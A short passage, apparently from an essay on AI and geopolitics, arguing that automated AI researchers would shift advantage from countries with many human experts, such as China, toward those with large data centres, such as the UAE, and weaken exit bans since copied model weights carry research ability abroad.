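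The location of human researchers would then matter less. China has more than a third of them, but it could lose some of that advantage because its companies would have fewer chips than their American competitors for running AI researchers. A small country with few experts but a large data center, such as the UAE, would gain. Exit bans would also protect less of China's expertise, since anyone who copied a model's weights could take much of the model's research ability abroad even if no engineers left.
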